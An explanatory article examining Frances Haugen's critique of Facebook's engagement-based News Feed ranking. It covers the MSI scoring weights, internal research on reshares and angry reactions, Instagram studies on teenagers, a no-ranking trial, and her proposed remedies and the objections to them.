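# Frances Haugen's critique of engagement-based ranking

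## How Facebook ranked posts and what Haugen said was wrong with it

Engagement-based ranking orders a social media feed by how likely each post is to draw clicks, reactions, comments or reshares. In 2018 Facebook rebuilt its News Feed, the personalised list of posts central to the service, around a weighted count of such responses that it called meaningful social interactions, or MSI. Frances Haugen, a former product manager at the company, told the US Senate and the UK Parliament in October 2021 that this ranking spreads hateful and divisive material, that Facebook's own researchers had found this, and that managers kept the system because the alternatives would slightly reduce growth. Legislators, academics and the company have since argued about how much of the harm comes from the ranking.

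Haugen had built ranking systems herself. She trained as an electrical and computer engineer, earned an MBA at Harvard, and from 2006 worked as a product manager at Google, Yelp, Pinterest and Facebook. At Google she worked on search quality, and at Pinterest she ran ranking for the home feed. In the record of her U.S. Senate hearing, *Protecting Kids Online* (2023), she says that in criticising such systems she was "damning 10 years of my own work". She joined Facebook in 2019, after someone close to her had become radicalised online. There she led product management for Civic Misinformation, a team that dealt with false content wherever Facebook had no outside fact-checkers, which was the case in most countries and languages. She later moved to counter-espionage.

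After the 2020 US election, Facebook dissolved Civic Integrity, the larger group that included Haugen's first team. She told senators that this was when she realized the company needed outside help. Cadwalladr (2026) reports in *We have a $1tn company acting desperate* that Haugen photographed internal documents one by one and gave them to Jeff Horwitz of the Wall Street Journal. In *We are worse off today than when I leaked the Facebook documents*, Pascual (2026) puts the number at 21,000. The newspaper began publishing articles based on the documents in September 2021.

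### How an engagement-ranked feed works

A user's friends, groups and followed pages produce far more posts than the user will ever read. An engagement-ranked feed first gathers these candidates. For each one, a statistical model trained on past behaviour then estimates the chance that this particular user will like it, comment on it, reshare it and so on. The software multiplies each chance by a weight that the company has chosen for that action, adds up the results, and sorts the posts from the highest total to the lowest:

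score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + (weight of a reshare × chance of a reshare) + …

The weights matter as much as the predictions. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a comment has a weight of 30. A post with a 1% chance of a comment and no chance of a like scores 0.30, so it ranks above a post with a 10% chance of a like and no chance of a comment, which scores 0.10.

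Facebook's real system had many more parts. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz's Wall Street Journal article on the 2018 change, mentions as factors the groups a user has joined, the advertisers paying for that user's attention and the stories that are popular at the moment. Facebook also lowers or removes posts that its "integrity systems" flag. These are the teams that deal with harmful content and their classifiers, programs that estimate how likely a post is to break a given rule. In written answers to senators, Haugen said that the scores had no common scale, so a post might get anything from −5,000 to 100,000. She also said that Facebook's own engineers poorly understood the effects of changes to the ranking.

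Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said the 2018 change was meant to bring friends and family closer together, and that he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. Facebook was also responding to a fall in comments, likes and reshares through 2017, a reason it publicised less. According to Hagey and Horwitz, the new points system gave a like one point. A reaction (one of the emotion emojis), a reshare without added text or a reply to an invitation earned five. A significant comment, a message, a reshare or an RSVP earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the total according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

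Take two posts, and leave the multipliers out:

| Interaction | Points each | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 200 likes: 200 | 40 likes: 40 |
| Reaction | 5 | none | 20 reactions: 100 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 4 comments: 120 | 15 comments: 450 |
| Total | | 320 | 590 |

Post A might be a wedding photograph and Post B an accusation against a local politician. Post B ranks well above Post A, despite having 75 interactions to Post A's 204, because it started an argument. The score does not depend on what the comments say, and Haugen told British legislators that until November 2020 an interaction could count as meaningful even if it was bullying or hate speech.

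Hagey and Horwitz describe the points as a measure of the change's success, so they only approximate the formula that ordered the live feed. The points also favour any post that people discuss, so a plea for advice about a sick dog could beat the wedding photograph in the same way. Haugen's case depends on the further claim that the posts people discuss tend to be the angry ones.

### Haugen's argument, step by step

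She made that case most fully in London, in the hearing published as the UK Parliament's *Consideration of government's draft Online Safety Bill* (2021). Her argument starts from the claim that it is easier to provoke people to anger than to move them to empathy, and that people are more likely to click, comment or reshare when they feel something strongly. As evidence, she described an internal report which found that the more hostile the comment threads under a publisher's posts were, the more likely readers were to click through to the publisher. Some of this correlation may come from subject matter, since a publisher that covers elections will probably get more clicks and more abuse than one that covers gardening.

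If anger draws more responses, a feed sorted by predicted responses will rank angry posts higher, even though nobody at the company asked for anger. The selection is stricter in large groups. Haugen said a group with half a million members might produce 500 or 1,000 posts in a day, but only the three most likely to spread reach a member's feed. She compared this to how the most contagious variants of a virus take over. She estimated, from memory and without a document, that about 60% of News Feed content came from groups.

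Publishers and politicians then adapt to the ranking. BuzzFeed, an online publisher, told Facebook that it was ashamed of some of its most successful posts on the platform. Haugen told the U.S. Senate that political parties were taking positions because Facebook distributed them, even though their own voters disliked those positions. If ranking has changed what people write, an experiment that gives a few thousand users a different feed for a few months will not undo the change, because everyone else will still be writing for the old feed.

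A company with no wish to spread hatred might still keep such a system, Haugen argues, because it needs people to write posts as well as read them. Facebook had run experiments that showed some users' posts to more people, to see whether getting more likes and reshares would lead those users to post more, and it did. On her account, the feed shows you posts you are likely to respond to partly for the benefit of your friends, who get a small reward each time you respond and so keep posting. Without new posts, users would have nothing to read and would not stay to see the advertisements.

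Facebook also rewards engagement in its advertising. It sets an advertisement's price partly by how likely people are to like, reshare or click on it, so an advertisement that draws more engagement costs less to run. If anger draws engagement, angry advertisements are cheaper. "We are literally subsidising hate," Haugen told the British committee. She did not compare actual prices, and asked that platforms disclose what advertisers pay.

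Her best-known example concerns Instagram, which Facebook owns. Company staff had tested an account that started with an interest in healthy recipes and followed the recommendations, and it reached content promoting anorexia within a week. Senator Richard Blumenthal's office ran a harsher test, posing as a 13-year-old girl who followed a few accounts about dieting and eating disorders. Within a day, the account received a large amount of similar material. These tests show what the system recommends to someone who keeps accepting its suggestions, but not how many real teenagers follow the recommendations that far, or how many of those were already looking for such material.

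Haugen also warned against judging the system by averages. She said the median user has a pretty good experience of Facebook. She had founded a project at the company that sorted users into clusters by the pages and groups they interacted with, and she reported that 4% of these clusters received 80% of the misinformation. The people most exposed were often isolated: recently widowed, recently divorced, or new to a city. Some looked at 2,000 posts a day, so moving a bad post further down the feed does not stop them from seeing it. She also argued that hatred concentrated in 5% of a population is dangerous because a revolution needs only 3% on the streets, but she gave no source for the 3% figure. Whether or not that figure is right, a study that finds no effect on the average user may still miss serious harm to a few.

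### The classifiers that were supposed to make ranking safe

Haugen cited a 2018 paper in which, as she read it, Zuckerberg admitted that engagement-based ranking is dangerous unless artificial intelligence removes the worst posts first. According to the documents she had seen, Facebook's classifiers caught 3 to 5% of hate speech and 0.8% of content inciting violence. She wrote to senators that Facebook's researchers expected to reach no more than 10 to 20%, even with substantial further investment.

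In its public reports, Facebook said its classifiers found 97% of the hate speech it removed. That can be true even if Facebook removes only a small share of all hate speech. For example, if there are 1,000 hateful posts, classifiers find 39, users report one more, and Facebook removes all 40, then classifiers found 97.5% of the removed posts, but 96% of the hateful posts stayed up. Haugen complained that Facebook published the first percentage when the public wanted to know how much hate speech stayed up.

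Facebook's protections were even weaker in languages other than English. Facebook said it supported 50 languages, but according to Haugen, most had a tiny fraction of the safety systems that English had. Ethiopia has about 100 million people and, by her count, six languages, of which Facebook's integrity systems covered two. Myanmar had no classifiers for misinformation or hate speech because too few people spoke the language. She recalled that about 87% of spending against misinformation went on English, the language of about 9% of users. Classifiers could also do damage where they existed. In what she believed was an Arabic dialect, they labelled 76% of counter-terrorism content as terrorism. Facebook used its ranking everywhere, including several places that lacked these safeguards and were already close to violence. Her job at the company best equipped her to make this part of her argument.

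Finally, Haugen explained why employees who saw these problems did not fix them. She said Facebook governs itself by metrics. Managers choose a number and let staff decide how to raise it. Once a thousand people have spent six months trying to raise MSI, changing the metric threatens all their work. Teams concerned with harm also worked separately from teams concerned with growth. One group of researchers found that frequent daily visits were a sign of what Facebook calls problematic use and most people would call addiction. Another group found that frequent visitors were more likely to still be on the platform three months later, and suggested finding ways to encourage more visits. In other cases, an integrity team would spend months on a change that cut misinformation by 10%, and then colleagues would add new ranking factors that brought it back.

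Bonuses may also have influenced Facebook's decisions. Haugen told senators that they depended on MSI, and suggested this was why Zuckerberg had rejected one proposed fix. But she described this explanation as a theory she and Horwitz had formed while trying to make sense of a meeting's minutes, so it deserves less weight than the figures she took directly from documents.

### What she did not claim, and what Facebook replied

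Haugen repeatedly declined to accuse Facebook of bad intent. When a British MP pressed her to call the company malevolent, she chose "negligent" and said that Facebook never set out to promote divisive content. She knew of no research showing that its ranking favoured the left or the right. She was also more careful about causation in writing than her critics sometimes acknowledge. In *Written Testimony of Frances Haugen*, addressed to a House of Representatives subcommittee that December, Haugen (2021) granted that Facebook "may not cause all of these problems" but said it had definitely made them worse.

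She also told senators that she had never worked on teenage mental health and knew the subject only from research that any employee could open. During the hearing, Facebook spokesman Andy Stone made the same point in a message, which Senator Marsha Blackburn read aloud. The point is fair about Haugen as a witness, but it doesn't affect whether the research she copied was sound.

Stone had already answered the larger charge in a statement to Hagey and Horwitz. "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," he wrote, adding that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is a good reply to the claim that Facebook invented polarisation, but Haugen claims that ranking made existing divisions worse, which could be true even if they were already growing. Showing it, though, requires separating the effect of ranking from the earlier trend.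 Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, gave the same reporters a milder response. He said that people will exploit any system that optimises for something, and that Facebook had an integrity team to deal with them, a defence that depends on how much the team could catch.

### How she puts it in 2026

Haugen returned to the news in October 2026 with the release of *The Social Reckoning*, Aaron Sorkin's film about the leak. In the interviews around it, she talks less about the formula and more about the conditions that allowed it. She told Connor in *Facebook whistleblower* that Zuckerberg is not evil and that there is nothing intrinsically special about Facebook. Societies spent 150 years working out how to govern physical technologies. They crash-test cars, and any environmentalist can scrape the paint off a mug and check it for lead. Meta, the name Facebook's parent company took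 in 2021, was the first to bring an intangible, personalised product to such a scale, and outsiders can't run a comparable test on it because every user's feed is different. She expects Zuckerberg to keep making bad decisions unless those conditions change.

She had been gloomier in June, when she told Pascual that people were worse off than when she leaked the documents. By then, though, juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles had found against Meta in cases about the safety of minors and addictive design. Her comments on AI in these interviews are about the chatbots that minors befriend and, in WKNO's *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen says helping whistleblowers is the best hope* (2026), the need to help whistleblowers, not the ranking of posts.

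## Facebook's own research on its ranking

Many of the documents Haugen copied are internal reports by Facebook employees on tests of the feed. Krishna Gade, who managed engineering for the News Feed from 2016 to 2018, describes the procedure in MIT Technology Review's *The Facebook whistleblower says its algorithms are dangerous. Here’s why* (2021). A team tries a new model on a small share of users, measures the change in likes, comments and shares, and drops the model if engagement falls too far. These reports are good evidence of what the company knew and of how a change affected people's feeds in the short run, but much weaker evidence of whether years of using a ranked feed changed anyone's beliefs or led to violence.

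Haugen also chose which documents to copy, and according to MIT Technology Review, she was trying to show that Facebook had wilfully left its problems unfixed. She told the UK Parliament that the company runs many experiments in parallel almost all the time, so the leaked ones are a small and probably atypical selection.

### Complaints from publishers and parties

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, told a senior Facebook official in an email that the most divisive posts were the ones going viral. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. Under the 2018 points system, 16,000 significant comments would count for as much as 480,000 likes. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on self-care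 and animals did not spread as easily. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". Haugen told senators that BuzzFeed was ashamed of some of its biggest successes, a stronger claim than the lines Hagey and Horwitz quote.

BuzzFeed had a commercial reason to blame Facebook, since its traffic fell 13% in the first half of 2018 compared with the previous six months. But Facebook's own data scientists took the email seriously and cited it in a memo warning that the company's approach had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

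Political parties said much the same. In an April 2019 report, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80% negative. The team blamed the change in ranking. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid them, but "ultimately 'you use what works'". Parties in Taiwan and India made similar complaints.

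A party that has turned nasty has reason to blame Facebook rather than itself, and the Polish figure is the team's own estimate, not a count of its posts. Still, the admission is embarrassing, and parties in several countries had no obvious reason to coordinate their stories. In Spain, the digital risk firm Constella Intelligence found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about politics rose 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan separatism in late 2017. That figure is less useful than it looks, because Spanish politics would probably have been angrier in those months with any feed.

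Some critics of the new ranking explained it differently. Brad Parscale, the digital strategist for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, told Hagey and Horwitz that "healthy" was a cover word for reducing the spread of conservative video. He had noticed political videos doing worse since mid-2017, months before the MSI change. Complaints like these show how publishers and politicians understood and responded to the system, but finding out what it did requires measurements.

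### Surveys, reshares and angry faces

Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many said their feeds had got worse. Staff also recorded benefits. According to one memo, posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy than posts from distant acquaintances, and users found them more meaningful. In tests that August, the change slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day, while time spent went down, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Hagey and Horwitz report that the effects of giving comments and reshares more weight outweighed these benefits.

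The researchers complained most strongly about reshares, writing that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among them. Haugen told the UK Parliament that in some countries reshares make up 35% of the News Feed. If, for example, 2% of reshares and 1% of other posts were false, reshares would make up slightly more than half of the false posts in such a feed. The rest would remain even if Facebook abolished resharing.

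People pass on gossip without software, so reshares might contain more falsehoods in a chronological feed too. This finding therefore does not by itself show that the ranking is at fault. Ranking matters if it shows people more reshares than they would otherwise see, as the 2018 weights did. In April 2019 one data scientist proposed reducing "deep reshares", where the person seeing a post is neither a friend nor a follower of whoever wrote it. He argued that harmful posts often went viral before Facebook could catch them.

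Facebook employees had a similar argument about the weights on emoji reactions. In late 2017, when the company was planning to count every reaction as five likes, an employee asked whether this would fill the feed with controversy. A post about buying a coffee might get a few likes, the employee wrote, while a story about Steve Bannon punching Hillary Clinton would get angry faces, each worth five likes. Colleagues replied that it was possible, and that the company was working to avoid promoting "engagement bait".

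By November 2019, Facebook's researchers had found that angry, "haha" and "wow" reactions were more common on political misinformation, toxic political posts and anti-vaccine content than on other political and health posts. A report the following month pointed out that Zuckerberg had once suggested the angry face to a user who wanted a dislike button, but that each angry face now counted four times as much as a like towards showing that user similar posts. According to a July 2020 report, the more "haha" reactions a political post received, the less likely its viewers were to consider it trustworthy, important or good for their community.

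Facebook lowered the weight of all reactions in January 2020 but kept them equal, because some staff were reluctant to judge which emotions deserved more reach. In September it approved new weights of 0 for angry, 1 for "haha", "wow" and sad, and 2 for love and care. In 2018, an angry reaction had counted as much as five likes. Drew Pusateri, a Facebook spokesman, said in 2021 that the company had tested several versions of MSI before launch and had kept refining the formula since. Facebook did keep changing the weight of the angry reaction, but nearly three years passed between the employee's question and the September decision.

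Other staff tried to measure political division directly. In a 2016 presentation, the Facebook researcher Monica Lee attributed 64% of all joins to extremist groups to the company's recommendation tools, mainly two features that suggested groups to users. Some of those people would presumably have found the groups anyway, and the system that suggests groups is separate from the one that ranks the feed. In 2017 Chris Cox, the chief product officer, set up a task force to study whether maximising engagement contributed to polarisation. The task force found that the two were correlated, and concluded that reducing polarisation would also reduce engagement. Its members described some of their proposals as "antigrowth", and Facebook did not adopt most of the proposals.

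A former Facebook AI researcher told MIT Technology Review that his team had confirmed in "study after study" that models which maximise engagement increase polarisation. He said the team could track users' positions on issues and watch them become more extreme. If so, these would be Facebook's most important studies, because they concern changes in belief over time. But the claim is one anonymous person's description. The studies' size, length and comparison groups matter a great deal, since people whose views are becoming more extreme anyway will also engage with more extreme material.

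### Downstream MSI and the April 2020 decision

Facebook's clearest test of a ranking fix concerned downstream MSI, a boost for posts that its software predicted would draw comments and reshares further along a chain of reshares. Suppose one post will draw two comments from a user's friends and no more, while another will draw one comment from them and twenty from strangers who receive it through later reshares. The boost can lift the second post above the first, even though the user's friends comment on it less.

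In early tests, reducing the boost for civic and health posts helped reduce the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. These tests are better evidence than the surveys or the reshare figures because staff altered one part of the ranking and observed the effect. Hagey and Horwitz do not say how large the reduction was.

The fix also depended on classifiers, software that had to recognise which posts were about politics or health. Haugen told the U.S. Senate that Facebook's classifiers were so bad at this that 80 to 90% of such content still received the full boost. Removing the boost from every post would have avoided this problem and worked in languages for which Facebook had no classifiers.

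Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, presented Zuckerberg with the idea of a wider change and described his answer in an April 2020 memo to colleagues. "Mark doesn't think we could go broad," she wrote. She said he was open to testing it but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

Accounts differ on what Zuckerberg turned down. Hagey and Horwitz write that Facebook was already making changes in a few countries, such as Ethiopia and Myanmar, and that he did not want to extend them beyond those countries and beyond civic and health posts if engagement suffered. Haugen told the U.S. Senate that he chose not to remove the boost, even in countries at risk of violence, if doing so affected the overall MSI figure at all. Her account is considerably more damning, because in it he protected a company-wide number even where the danger was greatest.

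Stepanov's memo is closer to the newspaper's version of how large a loss Zuckerberg would accept, since a "material" tradeoff is a higher threshold than any impact at all. The quoted lines don't show what he decided about the at-risk countries. Both accounts could be partly right if Facebook had reduced the boost in Ethiopia and Myanmar without removing it, but that is a guess. The lines also don't show how much the wider change would have reduced MSI. They do show that Zuckerberg heard a proposal to limit false and divisive content and made its launch conditional on engagement.

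In August 2021, a month before the newspaper's articles, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, the engineering vice president, said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. On those subjects he conceded a good part of Haugen's argument, but he did not extend the concession to the rest of the feed.

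### The trial of a feed without ranking

One leaked experiment is awkward for Haugen's critique. Kantrowitz reported in *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment* (2021) that Facebook tried removing the ranking and gave up. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) quotes the findings at length. In February 2018, a Facebook researcher almost entirely switched off ranking for 0.05% of users. These users engaged much less with posts and hid 50% more of them, but spent more time scrolling, apparently in search of something interesting. They saw more from groups, and twice as many posts from public pages they did not follow, often because a friend had commented there. They also saw more advertisements, so Facebook made more money from them.

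An anonymous blog copy of what appears to be Kantrowitz's article, *Facebook News Feed Only Showing a Few Posts 2018* (2022), also reports that MSI fell by 20% and that Facebook's measures of harmful content rose sharply, even though the researcher had kept the first stage of the ranking, which sorts posts for integrity before engagement. If the copy is accurate, the rise in measured harmful content matters most, because it is the opposite of what one would expect from Haugen's argument.

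Techdirt concludes that getting rid of algorithmic recommendations does little good, and that a company interested only in revenue would have switched the ranking off. The second conclusion is weaker because, as Techdirt acknowledges, people who have to search for news of their friends may scroll more at first but leave later. The blog copy mentions a chart of declining user sessions, and Haugen told the UK Parliament that Facebook's own research had found people were less likely to stay after worse experiences with harmful content.

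The point about content is harder to answer, but the trial tested an odd feed. It removed the ranking but kept everything that had developed around it, including enormous groups and the rule that a friend's comment could bring in posts from a stranger's page. The researcher noted that Facebook normally cut the distribution of those page posts "massively" because users complained about their quality. Everyone outside the trial also kept writing for the ranked feed. The result therefore counts against simply switching off ranking on Facebook as it was in 2018, but it is much less informative about a service designed from the start to show posts chronologically.

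### Teenagers on Instagram

Haugen said that Instagram's test account had started from healthy recipes, but press reports describe such a test as starting from an interest in dieting. In CBS News' *Facebook knew Instagram was pushing girls to dangerous content*, an employee posed in 2021 as a 13-year-old girl looking for diet tips. Fox Business' *Instagram curates anorexia images to teen girls who have eating disorders* describes a test user who first followed accounts obsessed with dieting and thinness, and hashtags such as #skinny. Both reports include a recommended account with almost the same name, "apple core anorexic", so they probably describe the same test. If the Fox Business description is right, the test shows Instagram intensifying an interest in thinness that the user had already declared. That is harmful for a girl with an eating disorder, but it doesn't show that Instagram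 leads healthy girls from recipes to anorexia content.

Facebook also asked teenagers about their experiences. In slides from March 2020, quoted by MIT Technology Review, 32% of teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse when they already felt bad about their bodies. Reports often shorten this to a claim that Instagram makes one in three girls feel worse about their bodies, omitting that the girls were describing times when they already felt bad. In notes on a slide deck from October 2019, Facebook objected that its research recorded participants' subjective perceptions and could not support causal claims about mental health. In notes on another deck, it said the results did not generalise to all Instagram users. Both objections are reasonable. The surveys also concern Instagram as a whole, so they do not isolate the effect of ranking; a girl may feel worse because of her friends'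 holiday photographs, whatever order they appear in.

A later internal study looked more directly at what the feed was showing real teenagers. Meta surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year about how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Its researchers then manually reviewed a sample of the posts each had seen over three months, counting those that prominently displayed chests, buttocks or thighs, judged body types, or dealt with disordered eating and negative body image. Reuters made the results public in *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025).

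| Share of what the teenagers saw | Often felt bad about their bodies (223) | Other teenagers in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Content close to eating disorders | 10.5% | 3.3% |
| Mature themes, risky behaviour, cruelty or suffering | 27% | 13.6% |

The teenagers in the first column are about a fifth of the sample, so an average across all 1,149 would have hidden much of the difference. This supports Haugen's warning against judging the system by its typical user. It also answers an objection to the test accounts, since these were real teenagers using Instagram as they normally did.

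The study does not establish that the posts made anyone feel worse. Meta's researchers wrote that they could not determine the direction of causation and that unhappy teenagers might be seeking the material out. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan who reviewed the study for Reuters, called its methods robust and thought it supported the idea that Instagram profiles vulnerable teenagers and feeds them more harmful content. She pointed out that much of what people see on social media comes from the feed rather than from searches. But the study had no comparison group with an unranked feed, so it cannot separate what the ranking added from what came through accounts the teenagers chose to follow. If a teenager lingers on such posts because she is unhappy, and the ranking then shows her more of them, her choices and the ranking both contribute.

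Meta's existing screening tools missed 98.5% of the sensitive content in the study. The company had built these tools to find posts that broke its rules, and most of this material did not, so the figure is not directly comparable to the similar failure rates Haugen reported for hate speech. The researchers said they were not necessarily surprised, because Meta had only recently begun building software to detect such content. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the study was proof of the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences, and that since July 2025 Meta had halved the amount of age-restricted content it showed to teenagers on Instagram.

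An earlier Meta survey, made public through litigation, covers harms that may have little to do with ranking. In 2021, 19% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 reported seeing unwanted nude images, and about 8% reported seeing someone harm themselves or threaten to, according to Reuters. Reordering the feed would not stop images sent in private messages, and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said in a deposition reported by Reuters that most sexually explicit images arrived that way.

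## What Haugen proposed instead, and the objections

Most of Haugen's remedies would slow the spread of posts regardless of their content. When Senator Brian Schatz asked what she would change as Facebook's chief executive, she told the U.S. Senate that she would share research with outside overseers and immediately bring back the "soft interventions" Facebook had used around the 2020 election. She uses "hard intervention" to mean removing a post or a user, and "soft intervention" to mean changing a setting that affects how far posts spread, without removing any.

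### Friction, reshare limits and moderated groups

Her mildest proposal would make users open a link before they can reshare it. The extra click stops some people from passing on an article they haven't read. Haugen said that Twitter had found this significantly reduced misinformation, and that Facebook was unwilling to bear the cost. This is a little unfair to Facebook, because Twitter only showed a prompt that people could dismiss, and Facebook announced a test of a similar prompt in May 2021, the month Haugen left. The requirement also wouldn't affect false claims that people post as text or pictures.

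She also wants to limit reshare depth, the number of times people have passed a post on before it reaches a user. Suppose Alice posts something, Bob reshares it, and Carol reshares it from Bob, so that it appears in Dan's feed. Dan's share button would be greyed out, and to pass the post on he would have to copy and paste it into a new one.

Such a limit barely affects most posts. Suppose every share shows a post to 100 new people, and one viewer in 200 reshares it. The post reaches 100 people from Alice, 50 through the first round of reshares, 25 through the second, and about 25 through all later rounds, so the limit reduces its audience by at most an eighth. Now suppose three viewers in 100 reshare it. Without the limit, the post would reach 36,400 people after five rounds. With it, the post reaches 1,300 after two rounds and spreads further only if people take the trouble to copy it. The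 limit most affects the posts that spread fastest, whether they are lies about an election or appeals for a missing child.

Haugen told the UK Parliament that this has the same impact as Facebook's entire third-party fact-checking system. In written answers to senators, she was slightly more careful and called the impact on misinformation "similar". She gave no figures for either measure. The comparison is also less impressive than it sounds because, by her own account, fact-checkers catch only falsehoods that reach half a million or a million people, and most countries had no fact-checkers.

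She said the limit would take 1% off growth. Elsewhere in the London hearing, she said Facebook avoided friction on reshares because it did not want 1% shorter sessions and 1% less revenue. These losses differ because a percentage point off annual growth compounds from year to year, while a single 1% fall in revenue does not. Facebook was making about $40 billion a year in profit, by her figure, and could have afforded either. It had also accepted a similar limit on WhatsApp, its messaging service. In April 2020, WhatsApp began letting users forward a message to only one chat at a time if it had already passed through five or more forwards.

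Haugen would require groups above a certain size, perhaps 10,000 members, to find their own moderators and have them check every post. She argues that a group people value will easily recruit volunteers, and that having to check every post will limit how much the group sends out. Haugen says that in 2021 anyone could open an account and, within five minutes, post to a group of a million people. Organisers could invite about 2,200 people a day. The group's posts then appeared in those people's feeds for a month, and if they engaged with any of the posts, Facebook treated them as having decided to follow the group.

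Haugen's rule is weak against hateful groups because their moderators will probably approve hateful posts. She told senators that extreme groups silence or expel members who question their beliefs. Her rule would therefore reduce how much such a group sends out without making it any milder.

### Break-glass measures

Facebook already had many safer settings, but it kept them for emergencies. These "break-glass measures," as it calls them, temporarily slow the spread of posts. Facebook identified about 20 of them before the 2020 election. One concerned live video, whose ranking score Facebook multiplied by as much as 600 when it could have used 60. For example, a live video with an initial score of 0.5 would score 300 with the larger multiplier and outrank an ordinary post scoring 100, but it would score only 30 with the smaller one.

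Facebook went back to its usual settings after the election. Haugen said that rioters used live video to coordinate on 6 January 2021, and that most of the safer settings were still off at five o'clock that afternoon. She would make them the permanent default, because a company that turns them on only in a crisis must first notice that one has begun. Facebook said it had switched the measures off because it did not believe in censorship. Haugen replied that a multiplier of 60 is not censorship. She is right about that, but she offered no evidence that the safer settings would have changed what happened at the Capitol.

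### Why she prefers rules that ignore content

Haugen favours these measures partly because they work in every language. A greyed-out share button works as well in Amharic as in English and needs no classifier. The measures also spare Facebook from deciding which ideas are good. In London, she complained that parts of the internet had portrayed her as a plant sent to bring in more censorship, and said she had found many solutions in the documents that "do not involve picking good and bad ideas".

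A rule that ignores content can still affect some speakers much more than others. A new political movement that depends on large groups and long chains of reshares would lose more reach than a newspaper with millions of followers. Some of her proposals also require somebody to judge posts, since a volunteer has to approve what appears in a large group and Facebook has to decide what counts as spam.

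### Ordering the feed by time

Haugen told senators that she strongly supported a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, with "a little bit of spam demotion". She pointed out that text messages already work this way. She guessed that people would view 20% less content each day but might enjoy it more because more of it would come from friends and family.

Haugen (2024), in *Testimony of Frances Haugen, Meta Whistleblower*, told Vermont legislators why companies had abandoned chronological feeds of friends' posts. She described the Facebook of 2010 as a sort of fancy email inbox. Friends and family did not write enough to keep users on the site for as long as an advertising business wants, so companies turned to algorithms that can always find something else to show. Haugen considers it an advantage that a chronological feed eventually runs out, but this is also the main reason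 a company would resist using one.

Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice president for global affairs, raised a different objection in television interviews in October 2021. He said people would see more hate speech and misinformation without the algorithms, because the same systems also push bad posts down. Facebook's 2018 trial of a feed with almost no ranking gives this claim some support.

Haugen conceded part of this. She told the UK Parliament that users will dislike a chronological feed if groups of 500,000 people are "just spraying content at people". She would therefore redesign groups to work like Discord, a chat service where messages appear in chronological order and people move into separate rooms when one gets too crowded. Members would go to a room when they wanted to read it, and its posts would not fill their main feed.

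That deals with the flood of posts from groups, but people also follow individuals and pages that post hateful or false things, and a purely chronological feed would show all of those posts. Facebook could sort by time and still demote whatever its classifiers flagged, but it would then depend on the same classifiers that Haugen considers hopeless.

Time order also rewards people for posting often. If a user follows 100 accounts that post once a day and one that posts 50 times, a third of the feed comes from that one account. Demoting spam would catch some of these accounts, but probably not a news outlet or a campaign with 50 genuine things to say. A cap on posts per account would help, but it would give people another rule to game.

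A company could also stop ranking by engagement and still rank posts. It could favour posts that users say in surveys were worth their time. Aviv Ovadya, a technology researcher, proposed "bridging-based ranking" in 2022, which favours posts that win approval from people who usually disagree. Haugen's objection goes beyond engagement, because she does not want computers deciding what people focus on. Her account of how staff chased MSI gives her some reason for distrust. But that account is more about how Facebook manages its staff than about ranking itself, and it does not settle whether a better-run company could rank well.

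Senator John Thune's proposed Filter Bubble Transparency Act would have let users choose a feed without such personalisation. Haugen doubted that choice was enough, because she worried that people would pick the more addictive feed even if it was leading their daughters to eating disorders. Facebook could reasonably answer that people who choose its feed like it. In Vermont, Haugen observed that some choices only work if others make them too. A teenager who would rather see friends in person, for example, needs those friends to put down their phones as well. Switching feeds may likewise not work while everyone else still writes for the ranked one.

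### Making Facebook liable for its ranking

Section 230 is the US law that shields platforms from most liability for what their users post. Haugen urged senators to keep that protection for posts but remove it for ranking decisions, because a company has only partial control over what people write and complete control over its algorithms. She thought Facebook would then drop engagement-based ranking.

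Daphne Keller, a legal scholar at Stanford, had argued in *Amplification and Its Discontents* (2021) that this distinction does not avoid the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A law that punishes a platform for amplifying certain speech burdens that speech much as a ban would. If people can sue a platform over what it promotes, it will demote lawful posts along with harmful ones to avoid lawsuits. The Supreme Court strengthened part of this objection in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), when it treated a platform's curation of its feed as protected expression, though it did not decide whether the same applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour.

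Haugen's best reply is that she wants to regulate how Facebook distributes posts, whatever ideas they express. This reply works fairly well for a reshare limit, which applies to every post. It works badly for liability, because a court cannot decide whether promoting a post did harm without considering what the post said. Removing Facebook's legal immunity would also not be enough to give anyone a case. Much hateful and false speech is legal in the United States, so a plaintiff would still have to show that Facebook had broken some law.

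In *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021), the text she submitted to the Senate, Haugen wrote that changes to Section 230 "will not be sufficient" and that regulation should start with full access to data for independent researchers. In her spoken opening statement, she instead called the changes important but said that they "alone" would not suffice.

The written and spoken versions of Haugen's proposal are mostly consistent, because a measure can be insufficient and still worth taking. Anyone suing over ranking would also need evidence of what the ranking did, which only Facebook has. The two versions are harder to reconcile with her prediction that liability would make Facebook drop engagement-based ranking. If she is right, changing Section 230 would do much more than her written statement suggests.

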